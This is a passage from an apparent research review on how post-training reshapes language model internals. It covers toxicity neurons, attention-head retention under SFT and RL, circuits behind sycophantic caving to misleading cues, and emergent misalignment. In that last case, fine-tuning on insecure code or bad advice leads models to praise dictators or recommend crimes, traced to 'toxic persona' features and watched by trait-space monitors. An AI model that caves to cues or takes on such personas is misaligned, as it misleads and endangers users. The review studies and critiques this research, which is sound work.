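A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no activations from the DPO model. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, choosing each direction using only the neuron's alignment with toxicity and the sign of its activation. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had under DPO, with a small loss in language quality. Tiny changes to many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much, though DPO may not do so in exactly the same way.

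Lee and colleagues were right that the toxic value vectors survive fine-tuning, and they also survive in the three newer models. But bypassing the toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity. In most of these models, the toxic neurons' output has little effect on the result, and many small changes elsewhere outweigh the model's tendency towards toxic text.

Both accounts simplify toxicity by treating it as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2 medium, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the division into four groups no longer worked.

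Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO makes small changes across the model because it penalises movement away from the original model, while Jain and colleagues' fine-tuning had no such penalty and could make large changes in a few places. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and data. Fine-tuning the same model on the same task with and without the penalty would test this explanation.

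### Which attention heads survive SFT and RL

Models often lose more of their old abilities with SFT than with RL. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with each method. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 40% to 69% with SFT and to 71% with RL. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 78% to 30% with SFT and to 76% with RL.

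In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL does less damage because it preserves more of the model's circuits. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. This model had already been trained as an assistant, so "base" here means the model before the new training.

To find a circuit, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one with the answer options swapped. Each attention head h has a mask value m_h between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's output on the original question, a_h, with its output on the altered one, a′_h:

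(1 − m_h)·a_h + m_h·a′_h

The search adjusts the masks to minimise

−log P(target) + λ Σ m_h

where P(target) is the probability of the answer to the altered question. The first term favours swapping any head that helps change the answer, and the second charges a price for each swap. If λ is 0.01, for instance, it is worth swapping a head completely if this raises log P(target) by more than 0.01. The masks gradually settle near 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 form the circuit.

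The circuit contained 297 of the 576 heads in the base model, about 265 after SFT and about 296 after RL. The SFT circuit kept 52% of the base circuit's heads, and the RL circuit kept 68%.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a chance level, because each circuit contains about half of all heads. A random set of 265 heads would include, on average, 265/576 of the base circuit:

| | After SFT | After RL |
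|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Share of base circuit retained | 52% | 68% |
| Share expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
| Difference | 6 points | 17 points |

The random share has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so both results are above chance, though the SFT result is only modestly above it. The larger size of the RL circuit accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point gap between SFT and RL.

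Rojas Nunez and colleagues studied only one model. They report no repeated searches or training runs, so it is unclear how much their results would vary by chance. If two searches on the base model shared 70% of their heads, for example, the RL result would not be evidence of change, and the effect of SFT would be smaller than it seems.

It is also unclear whether the RL model was trained from the SFT model or from the base model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues write that they trained it from the SFT model. If so, RL can't have preserved heads that SFT had already removed from the circuit, and would have had to bring some of them back to retain more than SFT. But their graph of retention during training shows both methods starting from 100%, as if both runs had begun with the base model. In that graph, RL retention falls to 69.8% after the first epoch and rises to 72.5% after the second, when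 SFT retention is 59.0%. Both final figures are somewhat higher than those above. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL may restore parts of the circuit, but the rise is less than three points in a single run.

The link to forgetting is indirect too. The researchers extracted circuits for the chemistry questions but measured forgetting on other tests, such as common sense, instruction following and programming. A head could drop out of the chemistry circuit and still function as before in those other tasks. More direct evidence would come from extracting a circuit for one of the forgotten tasks and putting the base model's heads back into the SFT model. If the old ability returned, changes in those heads would account for the loss.

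In this experiment, the RL model's output probabilities moved further from the original model's than the SFT model's did, yet the RL model kept more of its old abilities. This counts against a simpler explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that RL forgets less because its output probabilities stay closer to the original model's. The training also didn't concentrate on the heads that mattered most. The correlation between a head's importance in the base model and the change in its mask was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL.

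### Features after SFT and RL

Shi and colleagues trained the SFT and RL models separately from the same base model, which makes the two methods easier to compare. They compared features instead of attention heads, using a crosscoder, a network that learns one set of features to reconstruct the activations of two models. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and its score is the size of the fine-tuned model's vector divided by the sum of both sizes. If the sizes are 1 for the base model and 3 for the fine-tuned one, the score is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

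Most features scored close to 0.5 after both kinds of training. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which then changed little, while RL made smaller changes throughout training. Shi and colleagues then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on problems that only the RL model solved. Disabling a small set of these features made the RL model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them made the base model better, even on tasks not used to select them.

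The base model could therefore already use these features, which suggests that RL partly strengthened what was there. Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the RL stage of assistant training. But the comparison doesn't explain what happened to the everyday knowledge that SFT seemed to erase. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a score of 30% is not far above the 20% expected from guessing. The model may have lost the knowledge or just stopped using it in this format. Researchers could help separate these possibilities as Jain and colleagues did, by briefly training the model on similar questions and comparing its progress with that of a model that never had the ability.

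### How much two identical training runs differ

Most comparisons of SFT and RL have lacked a baseline for how much models differ between runs of the same method. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide one in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with each method, and the SFT and DPO runs differed only in random seed. For each model, they recorded which features in layer 14 tended to be active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They measured the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their sets of pairs.

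| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| RL, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

Two SFT runs differed from each other by more than half as much as either differed from the base model. Someone comparing the base model with only one SFT model would have attributed the whole difference to SFT. Even so, every SFT run was further from the base model than from any other SFT run, as was also true for Llama-3.1-8B.

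After RL, the model was better at its task, but its distance from the base model was no larger than the distance between runs. RL may still have made the same small change in every run, which this measure would not separate from the noise.

Four runs alone can't give strong statistical evidence. If the base model were like another run, each of the five models would have a one-in-five chance of being the outlier, so the p-value can't fall below 0.2, however large the distance. The comparison between SFT and DPO gives stronger evidence because, after the same number of steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the two methods had the same effect, the chance of such a complete separation in either direction would be at most 1 in 35.

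The measure shows only which features are active together, not which ones cause the answer. Chen and colleagues also ran a causal test, but its results changed direction depending on how many pairs they kept, so they don't claim that SFT changed the model's mechanism. Their RL runs updated all the weights, while the SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, so the RL distances are harder to compare with the others.

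All three comparisons suggest that SFT changes a model's internals more than RL does. Chen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the size of the difference, especially when it is based on one run of each method, as with the 52% and 68% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Repeating both runs with several seeds would show how much of the remaining 11-point gap is due to the method.

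## Cue-following through two public post-training pipelines

Gupta and colleagues followed one circuit through the post-training stages of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. The circuit leads a model to abandon a correct answer when the prompt points to a wrong one, for example when the user adds "I think the answer is B". Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circuit already exists after pre-training, and that post-training changes when and how strongly the model uses it. A common explanation is instead that post-training causes the behavior, since human raters can prefer answers that agree with them.

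### Cues, readers and writers

The tests use multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and everyday situations. A cue is extra text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. If B is the wrong option, the four main types are:

- a suggested answer, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a prior commitment, which is a fake earlier turn in which the model chose B
- a distractor fact, which is an irrelevant fact about B
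- a wrong few-shot example, in which the same question appears earlier with B marked as correct.

A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but chooses the cued option with it. Susceptibility is the increase in the cued option's probability. If a cue raises the cued option's probability from 5% to 35% while the correct option keeps 55%, susceptibility is 0.30, but the model hasn't caved. In finished assistants, caving rates ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue.

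To find the heads responsible for following the cue, the researchers took questions on which a cue had flipped the answer. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from the same question without the cue. A writer is a head for which this replacement often restores the correct answer and which attends mostly to tokens other than the cued letter. A reader is a head whose strongest attention usually falls on the cued letter.

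There is only weak evidence that readers find the cue and writers pass it on to the output, as their names suggest. Several readers had almost no effect when patched alone. Gupta and colleagues tested the path from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2B, where the writers also passed on the effects of three randomly chosen heads.

### Whether the heads existed before alignment

In the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the eight most effective heads together reversed 69% to 92% of held-out flips, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. However, the researchers had also used a fifth of the Llama test cases to select the heads. When they left one cue type out of the selection, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of its flips in the two models tested this way. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%, because the effect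 was spread over more heads.

These results show that different cues rely on the same heads in finished assistants, but they don't show when those heads formed. Gupta and colleagues therefore copied the base model's query and output weights for six readers and writers into the aligned model. This should have reduced caving if post-training had built cue-following into these weights, but the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B chose the cued option on 81–82% of the test prompts after the copy, compared with 80% before. Copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's share from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change the behaviour.

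The experiment rules out a change in the copied weights as the main cause, but not a change in the input that the heads receive from other layers.

An experiment on the Llama-3.1-8B base model is more direct because it leaves all the weights unchanged. The researchers put either eight turns of ordinary dialogue or three multiple-choice examples before each question, and cues then flipped many of the base model's answers. Patching three readers and three writers from the assistant version reversed 53% of these flips with the dialogue and 60% with the examples, while patching random heads reversed at most 7%. Patching only the writers had almost the same effect as patching all six heads, but patching only the readers reversed just 2–3%. This is good evidence that the writers already worked before alignment, but much weaker evidence that the readers did.

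Pre-training would plausibly produce such a mechanism, since hints in ordinary text are often right. When the researchers reduced attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level in Gemma-2-2B's assistant version, they removed 75% of the caving that wrong cues had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added.

### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

Assistants usually read prompts in a chat format, with markers that show who is speaking. Four of the six base models answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in this format. The caving rate counts only questions that the model gets right without the cue, so few questions remain, and the model may have got some of them right by accident. For example, a base model that always answered "A" would be right whenever A was correct and would never cave on those questions, so its caving rate of 0% would not measure how it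 uses cues.

Both kinds of model can read plain text, so Gupta and colleagues compared them in both formats, using questions that both models in a pair answered correctly:

| Model | Caving in chat format, base to aligned | Caving in plain text, base to aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% to 62% | 70% to 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% to 37% | 71% to 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% to 48% | 75% to 58% |
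| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% to 14% | 51% to 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% to 15% | 25% to 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% to 77% | 33% to 43% |

In chat format, post-training seems to increase caving in four models. In plain text, the increase remains only in OLMo-2-7B, and its statistical significance depends on whether the researchers read the answer from the letter probabilities or from generated text. Because people normally use assistants in chat format, the aligned models' lower rates in plain text may not describe their behaviour in real conversations.

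The choice of format may help explain why a group with some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attributed susceptibility largely to alignment, because base models followed the cue less and their activations contained weaker signals of it. They also found that different biases correspond to different directions in the activations. This is compatible with shared heads, since one head can write different vectors for different cues.

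### What activates the heads in chat format

Very little training is enough to make a base model follow cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base with LoRA on about 200 generic assistant examples without cues. After 50 updates, the model chose the cued option on 86–94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which was trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads found in Llama's assistant version undid 54–73% of the new flips, while patching random heads undid at most 3%. Even training on 200 programming examples raised the share of cued choices to 81–91%, although the eight heads then accounted for fewer of the flips.

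Dialogue in the prompt had part of the same effect without any training. With eight generic turns before the question, the base model's share of cued answers rose from 22% to 69%. A separate comparison used 41 items that the model answered correctly both with these turns and with the same texts stripped of their speaker roles. Cues flipped 46% of the answers with the roles and none without them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the 41 items came from only 11 questions.

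The simplest explanation is that the examples teach the base model to answer questions in chat format, and it then follows cues as it already did in plain text. The dialogue turns also raised its accuracy when no cue was given, from 3% to 25%. In any case, developers can produce cue-following in an assistant without any training examples that reward it.

The change may be mostly in the input that the heads receive. The researchers averaged the difference between the SFT and base models' layer 12 activations at the last token, then added this one vector to the base model. Its share of cued answers rose to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model on the same items and 18% for the base model with a random vector. A change in the input would also explain why restoring the heads' old weights made so little difference.

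### Swapping attention between the DPO and RL checkpoints

To study the RL stage, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of DPO and RL checkpoints from Tulu-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and OLMo-2 (7, 13 and 32 billion). Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The increases were modest, ranging from 0.036 to 0.116 in the two smallest pairs and from 0.009 to 0.036 in the larger OLMo-2 pairs.

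More extreme probabilities probably don't explain the increase, though they could make the effect of a cue look larger. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that Tulu-3's output probabilities become more concentrated from one stage to the next, but Gupta and colleagues found no reliable change in confidence on their questions without cues.

The 13 tests come from only five pairs of checkpoints, with one RL run each. The significance tests show that the result would probably hold for other questions, but they don't show that a second RL run would give the same result. Susceptibility rose in all four pairs with a measurable change. If each pair were equally likely to move either way, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight.

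The 70-billion-parameter pair showed no change (−0.001), but the released RL update was 45 times smaller, relative to the size of the weights, than in the 8-billion-parameter model. RL barely changed the larger model's weights, so this result isn't evidence that RL has no such effect in large models.

The readers' attention to the cued letter also rose from DPO to RL. This is weak evidence that attention caused the change in behaviour. The letter also appears among the answer options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option. Even without a cue, readers attended most to a given wrong letter on 22–47% of the questions that the model then answered with that letter, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly.

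Gupta and colleagues therefore changed the attention directly. They used the six layers just below the lowest reader, which are layers 10–15 in Tulu-3-8B and 12–17 in OLMo-2-7B:

1. Run the DPO checkpoint on a prompt and save the attention weights of every head in these layers, at all positions.
2. Run the RL checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace its attention weights in these layers with the saved ones. Its own weights still determine what the heads copy and how all other components work.
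3. Do this with and without the cue, and calculate susceptibility.
4. Repeat the experiment in the other direction, with the RL checkpoint's attention in the DPO checkpoint.

The fraction of the difference that the swap moves is

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

where S_own is the checkpoint's normal susceptibility, S_swapped is its susceptibility with the other checkpoint's attention, and S_donor is the other checkpoint's normal susceptibility. For example, if susceptibility is 0.30 after DPO, 0.36 after RL, and 0.32 in the RL checkpoint with DPO attention, M is (0.32 − 0.36)/(0.30 − 0.36), or 0.67.

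For suggested answers, the swap moved 61% to 73% of the difference:

| Layers swapped | Tulu-3-8B, DPO attention in RL / RL attention in DPO | OLMo-2-7B, DPO attention in RL / RL attention in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Six middle layers | 0.72 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.62 |
| Three reader layers | −0.29 / −0.27 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Writer layer | 0.68 / 0.64 | No separate writer layer |
| Middle and writer layers | 0.88 / 0.89 | No separate writer layer |

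This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed only the attention and then measured behaviour. The effect held in both directions, and the model still answered correctly without cues. The correlation would also have suggested the wrong layers in Tulu, where swapping attention in the reader layers moved susceptibility away from the other checkpoint's level.

The swap, like cross-model activation patching, doesn't show which weights changed. The samples were also small, with 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo.

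### The control that failed

Any large swap might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so the researchers also swapped attention in randomly chosen layers. They decided in advance that the middle layers had to move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest control set that contained no middle or reader layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers.

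Both sets contained layer 17, where Tulu's main writer is. Gupta and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results. They then drew 20 new sets of six layers for each model, excluding the middle, reader and writer layers. All 80 values, from 40 sets in two directions, were between −0.3 and 0.3.

The second wave is good evidence that an arbitrary disturbance doesn't produce the effect. It doesn't confirm the original prediction that the effect would be specific to the middle layers, because the researchers changed the exclusions after that prediction failed and reused the same questions. A safer conclusion is that the difference passes through several connected layers of the circuit, including the writer layer in Tulu. The swap also moved 48% to 78% of the difference for held-out cue types in the three cases with a measurable difference.

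Gupta and colleagues list 13 rules that their experiments didn't meet, which makes the evidence easier to judge. But they recorded the rules in a project log without external timestamps, so readers can't check when the rules were set.

### Beyond multiple-choice questions

On open-ended questions, Gupta and colleagues found that patching the circuit reversed only 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7% and 5% for the best random sets. Some of the heads may therefore help choose an answer letter and contribute less to agreement with users in general.

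*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives some evidence that such heads can do more than copy letters. It identifies "opinion heads" that respond to a user's stated opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the opinion named an option or described the answer in words. These heads also scored low on the standard tests for induction heads.

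### Other behaviours followed from stage to stage

Work on instructions also finds that base models already contain much of the information that assistants use. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo-2 models after pre-training, SFT and DPO. They used instructions that require different answers to the same query, such as an adjective's opposite or its comparative form. They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token and inserted it into a run that contained only the query and a filler token. This made the right answer rank higher, so the saved vectors carried information about the task.

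Even in the base models, a simple classifier could use these vectors to tell the tasks apart with over 98% accuracy. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches the model to use the vectors to select a circuit for the task. They base this on which attention heads were active along influential paths in one-billion-parameter models. They didn't test it by changing those heads, and they didn't study an RL stage.

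Patching two layers at once had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so a search that tests one component at a time could underestimate these vectors' effect.

Other studies find the largest changes at SFT. Laubrock asked models whether a human or an AI had written a German text and measured how well their answers separated the two, with zero as chance. On textbook summaries, the score of Apertus, an open model, fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at SFT, then hardly changed. OLMo-2-7B's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT, then rose slightly to −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RL. An Apertus hybrid that combined the first 8 layers of the base model with the other 24 from the SFT model scored 0.59, so the base model's early layers were enough to restore the ability. This fits the large effect of early layers in the cue-following experiments, although some of Laubrock's hybrids scored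 higher or lower than both original models.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern when OLMo-2-7B had to recall information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 to 58 per 400 at SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. But *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives 939,000 examples for OLMo-2's SFT stage, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RL. A larger change at SFT may therefore reflect the amount of training as much as the method.

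*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tulu-3 had learned from its SFT data. The later stages, DPO and RL, strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them.

The main counterexample to reuse comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to a two-stage circuit that they report is absent from the base model. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after DPO.

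A base model's failure to detect injected thoughts could have the same cause as its poor answers in chat format. The Gemma base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. But format alone doesn't explain why SFT failed too. Further training OLMo's SFT checkpoint with DPO produced a detection rate 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while using SFT on the preferred answers instead produced one 14 points below. Generic assistant examples were enough to activate cue-following, but detecting injected thoughts seems to require training that contrasts better and worse answers.

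## Emergent misalignment: comparing features before, during and after fine-tuning

A few hundred generic examples were enough to make a base model follow misleading cues in chat format. Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case of a small dataset having broad effects. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This behaviour appears in whole replies, so there is no obvious pair of tokens whose logits could be compared in a circuit search. Most researchers have therefore looked for changes in features, the patterns of activation that correspond to concepts.

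### From insecure code to harmful advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about other subjects. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter as well as the code.

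The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Another language model usually judges the answers, scoring them from 0 to 100. In a common version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold can substantially change the rate for the same answers.

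*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the normal one, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused the effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model. Because a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a set of example answers, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

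### Following a small adapter through training

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, made the effect easier to study. They used harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, and models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. A LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a single weight matrix was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter adds

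s · (a · x) · b

to the matrix's output, where x is the input, s is a fixed scale, and a and b are the trained vectors. The vector a determines how strongly each input activates the adapter, and b is the direction it writes to. Training can make these vectors longer or rotate them.

To detect a rotation, the researchers compared a vector's movement before and after each step t. With a gap of five steps, the measure is

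cos(v_{t+5} − v_t, v_{t−5} − v_t)

where v_t is the vector at step t. If the vector moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0), the two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. If it moves to (1, 1) instead of (2, 0), the cosine is 0. A peak therefore marks a turn.

Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition in which the adapter learned its direction for misalignment within a narrow range of training steps. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the transition appeared in several model families and sizes. It was visible in the trained weights and in how misalignment changed with the adapter's scale.

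The harmful answers can appear later than the internal change. The same paper reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) saw the behaviour change well after a peak during training in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss depends on the weights. The delay may occur because the adapter first turns in the direction that produces harmful answers, then has to grow before its output can outweigh the rest of the model's. Scaling up the adapter from an early checkpoint could test this explanation, since it would make the adapter larger without changing its direction.

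Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, dispute how useful the transition is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and saved the adapter every five steps. The rotation measure peaked near step 200 of the first phase, but the peak didn't match the change in misalignment. In the later phases, the measure had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

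These results are evidence against rotation as a general warning sign, but weaker evidence against the original finding. The later phases started with an adapter that already had a direction, so there was less reason to expect a single clear rotation. Rao and colleagues also seem to have compared the rotation of a rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from separate runs with rank-32 adapters.

Their experiment also shows how a superficial property of the data, such as answer length, can affect the result. At first, about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when the researchers trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model a second time.

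*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most of the runs examined, misalignment increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule didn't produce a model that learned the data equally well and stayed much better aligned. The researchers also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, so bad intent in the data can't be the whole explanation.

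### Detecting the change between checkpoints

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, followed four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in the activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For this they compared activations under instructions that expressed the trait with activations under instructions that contradicted it. Every ten steps, they then measured the drift along each direction:

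Δs = (h_k − h_0) · d

where h_k is the average activation at checkpoint k, h_0 is the average before fine-tuning, and d is the trait's direction.

A monitor that used all seven numbers missed 1.8% of the checkpoints with a misalignment rate above 6% and raised false alarms at 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it gave a warning no later than the behavioural test did. A third of the test runs used a dataset that didn't misalign these models, which probably helped keep the false-alarm rate low.

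Most of the drift lay along a single axis, but this movement isn't specific to misalignment. In Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the models in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, only less far. Two Llama runs drifted equally far along the axis, yet one had a misalignment rate of 4% and the other 29%. The monitor could distinguish these runs only by using the smaller differences between traits. With full fine-tuning, the total drift levelled off by step 10, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

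### Persona features in GPT-4o

Trait directions require researchers to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. An encoder turns the activation vector h into feature activations z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct h from them:

z = ReLU(E · h + c)

ĥ = Σ z_k d_k + b

Here E is a matrix, c and b are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature k has a direction d_k. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most feature activations at zero. If only two features are active, with strengths 3 and 1, the reconstruction is 3d₁ + d₂ + b. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

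Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pre-training text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers:

1. Run both models on prompts that can reveal misalignment, and calculate how much each feature's average activation increased.
2. Select the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. Steer the original model with each feature, by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and measure misalignment.
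4. Keep the ten features that cause the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

The strongest feature, labeled "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those with instructions to play a character. Several of the other features represented sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice.

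Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The subtraction result is more convincing because the researchers had selected features for their ability to cause misalignment. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature could increase factual errors.

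Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from pre-training text, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad character makes bad advice more probable and so reduces the loss on the narrow fine-tuning data. But the character is also associated with bad behaviour in other situations, so the misalignment spreads. If they are right, fine-tuning here strengthens something the model had already learned.

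However, the method favours this conclusion. The researchers trained the SAE on pre-training text because they expected the important representations to form during pre-training, and they used the same SAE after fine-tuning. The SAE could show that an existing feature had become more active, but its dictionary had no entry for a feature that fine-tuning had created.

The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. This shows that the feature can be more sensitive than the behavioural test. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad data, not the number of training steps, so the result doesn't show that the feature changes earlier within a training run.

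They could also reverse the misalignment with little training. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. The quick recovery suggests that the aligned behaviour was still easily accessible. But Rao and colleagues' experiment shows that recovery can depend on incidental properties of the data, such as the length of the answers.

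*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in several other models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the features that changed strongly had no apparent connection to alignment, so the size of a change isn't enough to identify the features that matter.

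### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf tested the persona explanation by intervening during fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of persona directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets of the same size.

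When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the step from narrow to broad misalignment. Nadaf also took the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they existed before the new fine-tuning but may not come from pre-training.

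Misalignment may also depend on the type of fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misalignment persona, while secure code hardly moved them. Full fine-tuning moved them away from it. Most experiments on emergent misalignment in open models used LoRA, so their results may not apply to models whose developers update all the weights.

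### Crosscoders

Finding features that are new after fine-tuning requires a dictionary that also describes the fine-tuned model. Training a separate SAE for each model makes it hard to match features between them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that SAEs with different random seeds learn partly different features, so a feature without a match may only reflect a difference between the dictionaries rather than between the models.

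Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for model diffing, the search for internal differences between related models. It is the kind of shared dictionary that Shi and colleagues used to compare SFT and RL. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations, h^base and h^chat, into a single activation for each feature j:

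f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + c_j)

The vectors e_j^base and e_j^chat determine what activates the feature, and c_j is a constant. The crosscoder then reconstructs each model's activations separately:

ĥ^base = Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

ĥ^chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + b^chat

Here d_j^base and d_j^chat are the feature's decoder directions in the two models. In its original form, the crosscoder minimises

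‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^chat − ĥ^chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Like Shi and colleagues' score, Lindsey and colleagues' original one compares the norms of a feature's two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give it as:

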